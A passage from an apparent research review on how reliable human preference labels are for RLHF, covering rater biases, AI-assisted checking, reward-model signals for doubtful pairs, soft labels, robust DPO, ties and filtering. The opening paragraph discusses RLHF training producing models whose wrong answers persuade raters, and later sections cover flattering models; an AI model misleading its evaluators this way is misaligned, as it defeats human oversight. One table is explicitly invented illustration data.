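The human measurements still hold despite the dispute. Raters approved more of the trained models' wrong answers, whatever had led the models to write them. Raters were also wrong on more than 40% of the reading questions before any of this training, so three minutes was too little time even then. The claim that ordinary RLHF produces such models is now much weaker, but it isn't refuted, because neither team measured whether people would catch the repaired model's remaining mistakes. A model that is right 72% of the time could still be very persuasive when it is wrong. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

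### Surface cues

Raters who can't check an answer have to rely on how it looks. Wen and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people approve flawed answers when they are long, agree with the user, or sound assertive. The evidence on assertiveness comes from Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo's *Human feedback is not gold standard* (2023).

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction score to more than 80%. On a benchmark about marketplace advice, the same training increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements. These results show that satisfaction can rise while honesty falls, but they don't show that the evaluators tried to spot the misleading parts and failed.

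Whether a model agrees with people also affects how much they approve of it. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model four sets of instructions, ranging from "objective" to strongly flattering. About 400 people either discussed policy with it or got its feedback on emails. On a separate test in which a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the objective version was accurate 81.9% of the time, the model without special instructions 59.6%, and the most flattering version 8.7%. The human participants still rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three.

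The study does not show that people mistook wrong answers for right ones, because the policy questions were matters of opinion and the accuracy figures came from conversations that the participants never saw. Neither flattering version scored significantly higher than the model without special instructions. The result is still a reason not to use satisfaction as a measure of accuracy.

AI judges may rely on surface cues too. In Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, two AI judges gave scores of 9.3 and 9.9 out of 10 to a polished pitch for a private tutoring company in China, although the country had banned such businesses in 2021. The team then had three judges write down relevant domain knowledge, and a scoring guide based on it, before scoring. The average correlation between judges fell from 0.64 to 0.43 for one model's answers and from 0.67 to 0.53 for another's.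 Agreement rose for educational and academic writing and fell slightly for literature.

Song and colleagues conclude that much of the earlier agreement came from shared shortcuts. The pitch is a good example, but the correlation may also have fallen because each judge wrote its own scoring guide in the new procedure instead of sharing one. Song and colleagues themselves find that separate guides can reduce the correlation to about 0.24, and that sharing only the headings restores much of the agreement. The drop therefore can't be attributed to domain knowledge alone. The experiment also tested only AI judges, so it gives no direct evidence about how domain knowledge affects agreement between people.

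A project can test whether surface cues sway its raters by preparing a plain and a polished version of each known-answer item, with the same content, and showing each rater only one of them. If polish raises approval of correct and wrong answers alike, it mainly biases raters toward approval. If it raises approval of wrong answers much more, it makes mistakes harder to spot. Separate versions for length, confidence and formatting would show which cue is responsible.

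### Whether time, expertise or AI help makes raters more accurate

Better working conditions might help raters catch mistakes they would otherwise share. When the help comes from an AI system, a rise in accuracy is hard to interpret, because raters can improve just by copying a more accurate system. Researchers should therefore report results separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong.

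In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had online workers check sentences written by Gemini, including 280 on which an AI fact-checker had been unsure. Showing workers the fact-checker's search results and quotations raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where its verdict was right, and didn't lower it where the verdict was wrong. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 86% where the verdict was right, but made workers significantly less accurate than unaided ones where it was wrong.

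The overall gain from showing evidence was four points (p = 0.023). Since the team tried nine kinds of help, at least one result that strong would appear by chance roughly one time in five. In a later round, with more practised workers, the same evidence made no detectable difference. Unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% by then, so practice may have helped more than the AI did. But the rounds took place at different times, so some of the improvement could have come from a change in who took part.

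In Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), *Confirmation Bias*, participants answered questions on law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time and participants were right 74% of the time, so they did no better than if they had accepted every AI answer. Research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, and several wrote that they had found nothing to contradict it. A second group also received research tips from GPT-4 and did no better. The study did not compare different amounts of time, so 20 minutes could still be much better than three minutes.

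Hearing both sides may reduce this deference. The extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), describes a smaller experiment in which people chatted with an AI system about similar questions, and some first read arguments for both answers. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after questioning either two AI systems that argued opposite sides or one that argued a randomly chosen side. Xu and colleagues showed people an AI system's two most likely answers to hard questions. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people reviewing court cases.

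| Trial | Help | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, hard sentences | Search results and quotations | 69.3% | 73.3% | 60.5% |
| Recchia and colleagues, 2026 | AI research tips | 74% | 73% | 75% |
| Recchia and colleagues, 2025 | Arguments for both answers | 69% | 73% | 75% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate between two AI systems | 63.2% (before) | 70.1% (after) | Sides assigned |
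| Rahman and colleagues | One AI adviser | 61.4% (before) | 60.0% (after) | 50%, by design |
| Xu and colleagues, hard questions | AI's two likeliest answers | 28.4% | 38.3% | 37.7% |
| *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* | AI assistant with citations | Not stated | 5.3 points higher | Not stated |

The debate result is encouraging, but the single adviser used for comparison was wrong half the time, which made it an unusually weak baseline. In the 2025 experiment by Recchia and colleagues, reading both arguments helped mainly where the AI was wrong, and the overall improvement was not statistically significant. In the trial by Xu and colleagues, accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by a non-significant 5.3 points where it was wrong, so much of the gain probably came from accepting correct suggestions. The court reviewers also finished 24% to 34% faster.

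Copying may also explain part of the gain in Anthropic's 2022 experiment, in which people who chatted with an AI system did better than either people or the AI alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the general-knowledge questions and found that people sent fewer messages when they answered correctly (4.5 on average) than when they answered wrongly (5.6). They suggest that people answered what they knew and accepted the AI's answer to the rest. However, conversations could also have been longer because the questions were harder.

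None of these trials used a randomized design to compare experts with other raters. The *EduPanel* experts missed 56% of the planted errors, so expertise doesn't guarantee accuracy. A project that hires experts should test them on tasks with known answers too.

Raters who use the same assistant will also agree more often, whether or not it is right. If each rater follows its advice on 90% of two-way choices and departs from it independently of the others, any two raters will agree 82% of the time, even if the assistant is right only half the time. To find out whether AI help is worth keeping, a project should use tasks with known answers to measure how often raters reject the assistant's advice when it is wrong.

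## Finding doubtful pairs when each has only one label

Developers who download a dataset with one vote per pair usually can't get more votes from the raters, so they must look for indirect signs that a label is doubtful. Most of these signs come from other models and may reflect the models more than the raters.

### Small reward gaps

The simplest sign that a pair is doubtful is a small reward gap, which is the difference between a reward model's scores for the two answers. The developer trains a reward model on most of the dataset, scores the remaining pairs, and repeats this with different parts held out until every pair has a gap. The scored pairs are held out because a model that has trained on a pair may have memorised its label. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.1 gives the higher-scoring answer only a 52.5% chance of being preferred. *PORT* (2026) lists dropping pairs below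 a gap threshold among existing ways to handle noisy labels.

A small gap can also mean that the reward model has learned too little about the subject. A model that has learned nothing about wool might give both jumper answers similar scores. Noisy labels elsewhere in the dataset can shrink the gap too. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) reversed some training labels at random, and the reward models' predictions moved towards 50%. A threshold chosen on one dataset may therefore not suit another.

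Zhang and colleagues tested whether small gaps identify the pairs on which raters strongly disagree. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a random pair with strong disagreement looks more doubtful than a random pair without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. With 500 test pairs per dataset, the margin of error is at least 0.05 either way, so most of these results are consistent with guessing.

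Score gaps between answers were somewhat better at identifying ties than differences in taste. One Bradley-Terry model gave its favoured answer an average 79% chance of winning when raters agreed on a winner, and 66% when most of them called a tie. A small gap is therefore weak evidence of a tie and no evidence that raters' tastes differ. Reward models that also estimate how much raters' opinions of an answer vary scored 0.58 to 0.65 at identifying strong disagreement, but Zhang and colleagues trained them on several votes per pair.

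*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) tracks the gap between DPO's implied rewards for each pair during training. It compares this gap with the recent average to weight three possibilities: the label is right, it is reversed, or there is no clear preference. On MultiPref, the average weight for "no clear preference" was 0.081 on unanimous pairs, 0.090 on divided ones and 0.100 where most raters chose a tie. The averages are in the expected order, but the differences are small. In a separate test with artificial ties, a similar difference (0.094 against 0.084) gave an AUROC of only 0.62. Cho and colleagues warn against treating the weights as an audit of the dataset.

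### Disagreement among reward models

A developer can also train several reward models and compare their gaps. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) describes ten models trained on the same data in different orders. An average gap near zero marks a pair as ambiguous, and a clearly negative average marks its label as possibly wrong. The standard deviation shows how much the gap varies between training runs. It is a separate signal from the average, because an ambiguous pair can still have a low standard deviation. In one such pair, the average was 0.003 and the standard deviation only 0.22, so the models consistently gave the two outputs similar scores.

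Models with similar training can also agree on the wrong answer. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) trained five small reward models, each on a random 90% of Anthropic's data. The models matched 66% of test labels, but their probabilities for the same pair typically differed by only about four percentage points. A developer who treated this agreement as a sign of accuracy would miss most of the errors.

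### When a model contradicts the label

If a reward model strongly favours the answer that the rater rejected, the rater may have made a mistake. But when neither answer is clearly better, the label is arbitrary, so a model will contradict it half the time. This may be why, in *PLC-DPO*, the weight for a reversed label detected the artificial ties slightly better than the weight for no clear preference (AUROC 0.66 against 0.62).

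Suppose 30% of pairs are toss-ups, and on the rest the rater and the model are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. The model will contradict 37% of labels. Of those contradicted labels, 40% are on toss-ups, 30% are human mistakes and 30% are correct labels that the model wrongly contradicts. Reversing them all would introduce as many errors as it fixed. Reversing labels reduces errors only if the model is more accurate than the raters on the pairs being relabeled, and high confidence alone doesn't establish that.

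### AI judges, similar answers and slow votes

Another test is to ask an AI judge which answer is better, then ask again with the order swapped. Suppose the judge rates answer A better by $d$ and has a bias $b$ towards whichever answer comes first. When A comes first, the judge chooses it if $d+b$ is positive. When A comes second, the judge chooses it if $d-b$ is positive. The verdict therefore reverses only when the bias is larger than the difference. A strongly biased judge will reverse even on obvious pairs, and an unbiased one may never reverse, even on a near-tie. A judge's choice can also vary by chance, so each order needs several runs.

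Zhang and colleagues found that a judge allowed to declare ties still picked a winner on 74% of MultiPref pairs where people disagreed and 73% of pairs where they agreed on a winner. On pairs that most people called a tie, it picked a winner 43% of the time. Like reward gaps, the judge's verdicts gave some indication of ties but not of conflicting preferences.

Doubtful pairs can be found without a model of preferences by measuring how similar the two answers are. Shen and colleagues converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning (an embedding) and measured the angle between the two lists. Anthropic's data contained many more similar pairs than UltraFeedback, a dataset with labels from GPT-4. For reward models with at least a billion parameters, training on data without the pairs whose similarity was above 0.8 made little difference compared with training on a random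 sample of the same size. Similarity works well for finding near-duplicates, but a small change in wording can make one answer much worse, such as replacing "wool detergent" with "bleach" in instructions for washing a jumper.

*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) found that model errors on two datasets were concentrated in pairs of answers of similar length. The paper attributes this to subjective preferences, but a model that relied on length as a clue would show the same pattern. Filtering by the model's confidence improved label quality only slightly.

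If the software recorded how long each vote took, a slow vote is another clue that a pair is doubtful. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that faster choices often indicate stronger preferences, and compares times only within groups of similar votes, such as those by the same person. Even then, a vote may be slow only because the answers were long.

### A committee of eight reward models

In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) checked Anthropic's labels with eight reward models that were leading at the time but are now long out of date. They sorted the pairs by how many models agreed with the human label.

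| Models agreeing with the label | Helpfulness data | Harmlessness data | All data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

Most of the models therefore contradicted about 26% of the labels, but this doesn't mean that 26% of the labels are wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) uses another method and estimates 39% noise in the same dataset, and from 3.6% to 48% in other human-labelled datasets. Such estimates depend heavily on the method used to detect noise.

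To find out why labels were unreliable, Yeh and colleagues had three annotators judge 40 pairs from each of the four groups, which gave 480 judgements. Annotators could choose "both are good" or "both are bad" and had to explain their choices. The study identified six sources of unreliability:

| Source | All eight models contradicted the label | Both answers bad | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
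| Human mistake | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Highly subjective question | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds for the same criterion | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Harmful advice in both answers | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| False or irrelevant content in both answers | 9% | 36% | 4% |

The 64% covers only pairs where most of the new annotators also opposed the original label. The percentages in that column are consistent with 33 such pairs in a sample of 40, 21 of them clear mistakes. If those counts are right, only about half of the labels that all eight models contradicted were clearly wrong, and on seven pairs the new majority did not oppose the original label. If the models were each 75% accurate and made independent errors, all eight would contradict a correct label only about once in 65,000 pairs, so they probably shared errors or preferences.

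The cleaning method reverses every label that all eight models contradict. It also deletes the harmlessness pairs on which one to three models agreed with the label, about 8% of the dataset, because both answers in these pairs were often bad. It keeps the remaining pairs, including those where the choice is a matter of taste. If a textile conservator had chosen the safe jumper answer and all eight models favoured the one with numbered steps, this method would replace a correct label with one that favours the answer recommending bleach.

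Yeh and colleagues trained one model on the cleaned data and another on the original. GPT-4o judged the first model's output at least as good as the second's on 77 of 100 prompts. Two equally good models would score above 50% on this measure, because ties count as successes. Reward models like those on the committee typically learn from datasets such as UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, so GPT-4's preferences may have influenced both the cleaning and the test. The model trained on cleaned data also predicted 83% of test labels correctly, compared with 72% for the other, but each was tested on its own version of the labels, and the cleaned labels were probably easier to predict.

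### Combining human checks with reward models

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used human annotators to help filter a pool of 40 million public preference pairs, most of them containing text by language models. In the first stage, annotators checked some labels using search engines and AI assistants, but made the final decisions themselves. Language models then labelled other pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as examples. The team trained a reward model on these labels, tested it on the human-checked pairs and looked for more pairs like those it got wrong.

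After eight rounds, they trained a second reward model only on human-checked labels. The two reward models and the AI judges then filtered the remaining pairs without further human checks. The final dataset has 26 million pairs.

The team relabelled the human-checked pairs to compare labelling methods. AI alone matched the existing labels on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones. People without AI tools matched 81% and 76%, and the full combination of people, AI and similar examples matched 93% and 84%. The comparison is biased towards the combination because people using AI tools had also produced the existing labels.

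A better test asked people whether they agreed with the filter's decisions to keep or reverse labels:

| Reward models used as the filter | People agreed with kept labels | People agreed with reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Older 8-billion-parameter model | 69% | 57% |
| Older 27-billion-parameter model | 72% | 61% |
| Both older models | 71% | 60% |
| New model from the first stage | 78% | 79% |
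| New model trained only on human-checked labels | 84% | 88% |
| Both new models | 86% | 92% |

Combining the two older models was no better than using the larger one alone, as we would expect if the two shared errors. People rejected about 40% of their reversals. Reward models that differ from one another can also be hard to find. Liu and colleagues report that 16 of the top 20 on one leaderboard shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data.

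The results for the new models are encouraging, although the paper gives no sample sizes for this test. But annotators discarded pairs they couldn't decide on and prioritized objective, uncontroversial ones, so the pipeline is better evidence that filters can find wrong labels than that they can find indistinguishable pairs. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some discarded pairs may have been correct and useful.

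### Small gaps between good answers

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, show why it can be a mistake to discard every pair with a small gap. They scored all the answers to each prompt and plotted the average score against the variance. When each prompt has only two answers, ranking pairs by variance is the same as ranking them by gap. They trained models on the third of the data with high average scores and low variance, where each prompt had several good answers of similar quality.

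A model trained on this third of UltraFeedback with SimPO, a relative of DPO, won 25.2% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval benchmark, compared with 17.5% when trained on all the data and 4.9% when trained on a random third. With DPO, the selected third did about as well as the full dataset (17.7% and 18.2%). On a smaller dataset with human labels, all the subsets performed about equally, so the advantage may not hold for human votes.

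The same paper looks for wrong labels by comparing them with the scores, which in the main experiments measured similarity to a GPT-4o reference answer. For one question that asked only for a singer's name, the correct answer, "LaVern Baker", had a lower UltraFeedback rating than two wrong answers but the highest similarity score. However, the comparison uses cosine similarity, which can miss cases where the labels and scores rank the answers in opposite orders. For example, labels of 3 and 4 and scores of 0.9 and 0.8 have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Replacing the most suspicious 1% of labels raised the win rate on MT-Bench from 25.6% to 28.8% with DPO but lowered it from 30.9% to 28.1% with SimPO.

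### Checking the signals against new votes

Before deciding what to do with flagged pairs, a project should test its signals on its own data:

1. Draw pairs at random from the whole dataset, including pairs that no signal flags.
2. Collect at least four new votes on each, since three can't separate a mix of obvious pairs and toss-ups from pairs that are all moderately hard. The raters should resemble the original ones and should not see the original label.
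3. Decide in advance what counts as a near-even split, such as 2–2.
4. Calculate each signal with models that haven't trained on these pairs. Choose thresholds on one part of the sample and test them on the rest.
5. Calculate precision, the share of flagged pairs that split evenly, and recall, the share of evenly split pairs that the signal flags.

MultiPref, with four votes per pair, is useful for a trial run. In the invented results below, 88 of 400 test pairs split 2–2.

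| Signal (invented data) | Pairs flagged | Of these, split 2–2 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 100 | 22 | 22% | 25% |
| Small reward gap | 100 | 27 | 27% | 31% |
| AI judge reverses | 80 | 24 | 30% | 27% |
| Perfect detector of toss-ups | 120 | 45 | 38% | 51% |

The last row assumes that 30% of pairs are toss-ups and that raters are 80% accurate on the others. Even a perfect detector of toss-ups has low precision, because four raters guessing at random split 2–2 only 37.5% of the time. With ten votes, and anything from 4–6 to 6–4 counted as near-even, its precision would be 66%. The judge's 30% should therefore be compared with 22% for random choice and 38% for perfect detection, not with 100%. The judge's result could also be luck, since 20% of the pairs it didn't flag split evenly too, and reliably detecting that 10-point difference would take about 1,000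 pairs.

To test a signal meant to find wrong labels, the project should separately measure how often new raters vote against the original label. If three or four of the new raters support a label that the signal would reverse, the signal has probably flagged a correct label. New raters can share the original raters' mistakes, so experts should also check a random sample of the contradicted labels.

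## Choosing whether to discard, relabel, record a tie or reweight

A developer who finds a doubtful pair can drop it, get a better label, record a tie, or keep the pair and change how it affects training. Dropping it takes the least work, and in published tests it often produces better models. But most of those tests used data with a single label per pair. When a project has several votes per pair, dropping a pair with a split vote discards information about how close the answers are.

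### Training on the share of votes

A soft label is a training target that gives the share of raters who preferred each answer instead of a single winner. Suppose a share $q$ of the votes goes to answer 1, and $g$ is the reward gap between answers 1 and 2. The Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over the votes, is

$$L(g) = -q\log\sigma(g) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-g)$$

and its slope is

$$\frac{dL}{dg} = -q\,(1-\sigma(g)) + (1-q)\,\sigma(g) = \sigma(g) - q$$

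The slope is negative when $\sigma(g)$ is below $q$ and positive when it is above, so the loss is smallest where $\sigma(g) = q$. At that point, $g = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$, the log-odds of the vote share. Training therefore pushes the gap toward 1.39 for a 4–1 vote, 0.41 for a 3–2 vote, and zero for an even split.

The loss for a 5–0 vote has no such minimum, so training keeps pushing the two answers' scores apart, just as it does with a single recorded winner. One fix is to add an imaginary vote to each side, which turns 5–0 into 6–1 and gives a target gap of 1.79.

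Soft labels need no special software, because listing five votes as five training examples gives the same average loss. Collecting the votes is the expensive part. Five votes can't split evenly, so even when raters are guessing, the label on a toss-up is at least 60–40 one way or the other. These errors mostly cancel if the model learns patterns across many pairs, but not if it memorises individual ones. Soft labels also don't correct errors that raters share, so the 3–2 vote on the jumper answers would still favour bleach.

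In DPO, the gap is relative to the reference model, so an even split doesn't teach the model to write both answers equally often. If the reference model is ten times as likely to write the first answer as the second, a trained model with a gap of zero has the same ratio.

Developers can also reweight pairs by how strongly raters said they preferred the winner. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues tried this with a strength $m$ from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better). A margin loss, $-\log\sigma(g-m)$, where $g$ is the gap between the two responses' predicted rewards, trains the model to produce wider gaps for stronger preferences. A scaled loss, $-m\log\sigma(g)$, makes strong preferences count up to three times as much as slight ones. On RewardBench, a test of 2,985 comparisons, the plain loss and the margin loss both scored 91.5 and the scaled loss 92.7. When training started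 from a model that already predicted helpfulness ratings, the plain, margin and scaled losses scored 92.7, 93.0 and 93.7. These gains are small, and the team had already removed the pairs with no clear overall preference, so the results provide little evidence about how reweighting affects the most doubtful pairs.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that gives each answer a probability for every rating on a scale. In principle, those probabilities can have two peaks where raters are divided. But training maximises the probability that the chosen answer gets a strictly higher rating than the rejected one, which pushes their ratings towards opposite ends of the scale. The model still needs the divided votes in its training data to learn that people disagreed.

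### Correcting for a known error rate

A developer with one vote per pair has no vote share to train on. One alternative is to assume that every label has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of being reversed and to build that into the loss. Mitchell proposed a smoothed version of DPO along these lines in 2023. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, compare it with a version of their own. If $\ell(w,l)$ is the ordinary DPO loss and $\ell(l,w)$ is the loss with the label reversed, the two are

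$$L_{\text{smooth}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(w,l) + \varepsilon\,\ell(l,w) \qquad L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(w,l) - \varepsilon\,\ell(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The smoothed loss gives every pair the same soft label. With $\varepsilon$ at 10%, each label counts as a 90–10 vote, so no pair has a target gap above 2.2. This limits overconfidence but doesn't undo the errors. Averaged over many random reversals, the robust loss equals the ordinary loss on correct labels, so the effect of the errors cancels out.

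Suppose 80% of people prefer one kind of answer, and 10% of the labels are then reversed at random. The labels now favour it 74% of the time. Ordinary DPO learns 74%, the robust version recovers 80%, and the smoothed version learns 69%, which is further from the true 80% than ordinary DPO's result.

The robust correction divides by $1-2\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the label error rate, so it breaks down as the error rate approaches 50%. At 40%, it multiplies the loss on each label by three and subtracts twice the loss on the reversed label. At 50%, it is undefined. Chowdhury and colleagues show that the method needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as ordinary DPO needs with clean labels. That is 1.6 times as many at an error rate of 10%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%. When raters cannot tell two outputs apart, their labels are random, so there is no preference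 to recover.

Real datasets mix clear pairs with toss-ups, and a single error rate fits neither. Suppose 30% of pairs are toss-ups and 10% of the labels on the others are wrong. If half of the toss-up labels count as wrong, the average error rate is 22%. A robust loss set to that rate correctly leaves the toss-ups at 50%. On the clear pairs, its target is (0.90 − 0.22)/0.56, or 121%. A probability cannot exceed 100%, so training widens the score gaps on those pairs without limit. *RE-PO* argues against treating all labels as equally reliable, since annotators differ in expertise and effort.

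Chowdhury and colleagues tested the losses by training GPT-2 to write positive film reviews from 10,000 pairs, with 40% of the labels reversed. A sentiment classifier then scored the reviews, and the best possible score was about 1. With the noisy labels, the robust version scored 0.99, ordinary DPO scored 0.88 and the smoothed version scored 0.83. Ordinary DPO with clean labels also scored 0.99. These were ideal conditions, because the researchers had removed close pairs, reversed labels at random and knew the error rate.

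On Anthropic's dialogue data, with $\varepsilon$ set to 10%, Llama 2's win rate improved over the starting model by 51.2% with the robust loss, 45.8% with ordinary DPO and 39.2% with smoothing. However, smoothing helped when the team trained a separate reward model on the film reviews (0.87 against 0.78).

*ROPO* (2024) cites estimates that 20% to 40% of preference labels are noisy, and a finding that a 10-percentage-point increase in noise can cut DPO's win rate by 30%. But it counts both incorrect and ambiguous preferences as noise, and only the incorrect ones have a correct label to restore. *DPO-PRO* instead penalises a model for being confident where the preference signal is weak, which suits toss-ups better.

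### Recording ties

If raters could press a tie button, the developer can train on ties directly. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, describe the two standard extensions of Bradley-Terry. Rao and Kupper's model from 1967 assumes that people can't see a difference smaller than some threshold $\eta$:

$$P(1 \text{ wins}) = \sigma(g-\eta) \qquad P(2 \text{ wins}) = \sigma(-g-\eta) \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 1 - \sigma(g-\eta) - \sigma(-g-\eta)$$

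Davidson's model from 1970 adds a tie term $\nu$ and leaves the odds between the two answers unchanged whenever a rater does pick a winner:

$$P(1 \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{g/2}}{e^{g/2}+e^{-g/2}+\nu} \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{g/2}+e^{-g/2}+\nu}$$

In both models, ties are most common when the gap between two answers' scores is zero, so a tie vote pulls the scores together. The models differ in how quickly ties become rarer as the gap grows. If both predict 18% ties between equally good answers, then at a gap of 2 the first predicts 8% and the second 12%. A project with enough tie votes can check which model fits better.

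Neither fits public chatbot votes well. On Chatbot Arena data, Ameli and colleagues found that predicted ties were off by more than 10% when a single parameter controlled how often all pairs of models tied. Giving each model its own tie parameters cut the error by a factor of about a hundred. Adding parameters always improves the fit, but an improvement that large suggests that ties depend on more than the difference in quality.

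Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, use the Rao-Kupper formula to train reward models. They also work out what happens when a project has no tie button and raters guess instead. The guesses split evenly, so the learned gap $\hat g$ is smaller than the true gap $g$:

$$\hat g = g + \log\frac{2\theta + (1+\theta^2)e^{-g}}{1+\theta^2+2\theta e^{-g}}, \qquad \theta = e^{\eta}$$

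Liu and colleagues call this bias significant, but its size depends on how common ties are. If raters would call 18% of equally good pairs a tie, a true gap of 1 is measured as 0.97. At 35% it is measured as 0.89, and at 60% as 0.66. For most projects, forcing a choice therefore shrinks the average gap only slightly. The bigger problem is that nobody can tell afterwards which votes were guesses.

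Fine-tuning with the tie-aware loss beat ordinary fine-tuning in the paper's experiments, but the tie labels came from language models. The paper lists the lack of human-labelled ties as its main limitation.

Developers shouldn't record a tie just because two answers received equal ratings. In HelpSteer2, raters showed a consistent preference on 45.5% of pairs whose answers had the same helpfulness score. Developers also shouldn't include votes for "both bad" or "I cannot tell" in a tie model.

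### Draws between chatbots

Elo, the rating system used in chess, treats a draw as a sign that two players are equally good. For chatbots, a draw is only weak evidence of that. If one chatbot is rated 200 points above another, its expected score under Elo is 0.76, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. A draw is below that expected score, so it moves the two ratings closer together.

Tang and colleagues tested whether those updates help. They went through about 160,000 votes from three public datasets in date order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating the ratings. They tested Elo and three other rating systems, with and without updates after draws. Ignoring draws raised the share of correct predictions in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and system, by an average of 0.5% to 3% depending on the system, even though draws were still among the results to be predicted.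 Leaving out the same number of votes at random made no difference, so the gain didn't come from using less data.

These improvements are relative. On one dataset, the accuracy of predictions from Bradley-Terry ratings rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Still, if draws were informative about the models, discarding a third of the votes should make predictions worse. The most likely explanation is that draws cluster on very easy and highly objective questions.

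This is a reason to leave draws out of a leaderboard, or to adjust for the question, but not to leave them out of reward-model training. A reward model scores the two answers themselves, and a tie can be the correct label for them.

### How filtering exaggerates preferences

Filtering by agreement distorts the preferences in the remaining data. Suppose that on each of many similar pairs, 75% of raters prefer the answer with numbered steps, so the true log-odds are $\log 3$, or 1.10. If five raters judge each pair, all five choose the numbered answer on 23.7% of pairs and the other answer on 0.1%. If the project keeps only these unanimous votes, the numbered answer wins 243 times for every loss, and the log-odds rise to $5\log 3$, or 5.49, five times the true value.

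The same holds for any preference, because requiring $n$ unanimous votes multiplies the log-odds by $n$. Recording only the majority winner also exaggerates the preference, though less.

| Raters who prefer the answer | True gap | Gap from majority winners | Gap from 5–0 votes only | Pairs kept by the 5–0 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.77 | 2.03 | 9% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 2.16 | 5.49 | 24% |
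| 90% | 2.20 | 4.75 | 10.99 | 59% |

Filtering can turn a mild preference into a strong one. If 60% of people prefer longer answers, the reward model learns that the longer answer wins 88% of the time. Reinforcement learning then acts on the exaggerated reward gap. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 1$, the best policy multiplies the odds of the numbered answer by 3 when the gap is 1.10, and by 243 when it is 5.49. A developer may not notice the exaggeration, because a test set filtered the same way will appear to confirm the reward model's confidence.

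Dropping individual votes that disagree with the others has a similar effect. HelpSteer2-Preference keeps only the three most similar votes, so ratings of −2, −2, 1, 1 and 1 on the strength scale are reduced to three 1s, and a 3–2 split becomes a unanimous slight preference. When five raters make a two-way choice, the three most similar votes are always unanimous, so the rule is the same as recording the majority winner.

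The team rounded the averages before dropping pairs that average zero, so the rule also removes pairs on which two of the three raters chose the same answer. Votes of −1, −1 and 1, for example, average −0.33, which rounds to zero. After these steps the dataset had 7,118 pairs. The rise in kappa is not evidence that a model trained on these pairs will be better.

### What happens when developers drop pairs

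Two studies from 2025 tested this directly, on models that are now long out of date. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on all the pairs in Anthropic's data, sorted the pairs by the gap between the two answers' rewards, and trained a new reward model on the 40% to 90% of pairs with the largest gaps. GPT-4 then compared the resulting language models' answers with those people had chosen in the original data.

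Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, removed "difficult" pairs from UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4. They split the data in half at random three times, trained a DPO model on each half, and measured its loss on each pair in the other half. Then they kept the 50% of pairs with the lowest average loss and trained on them from easiest to hardest. They measured win rates against answers from GPT-4 Turbo.

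| Study | Starting model | Pairs removed | Win rate, all data | Win rate, filtered | Win rate, best random subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | OpenLLaMA 3B | 60% | 64.8% | 69.9% | 61.5% |
| Lin and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 40% | 80.1% | 89.8% | 80.5% |
| Lin and colleagues | Mistral 7B | 50% | 64.3% | 75.0% | 68.8% |
| Lin and colleagues (DPO) | Llama 2 7B | 40% | 66.8% | 73.6% | 62.2% |
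| Gao and colleagues (DPO) | Mistral 7B | 50% | 12.5% | 28.9% | – |
| Gao and colleagues (DPO) | Llama 3 8B | 50% | 15.5% | 25.3% | – |
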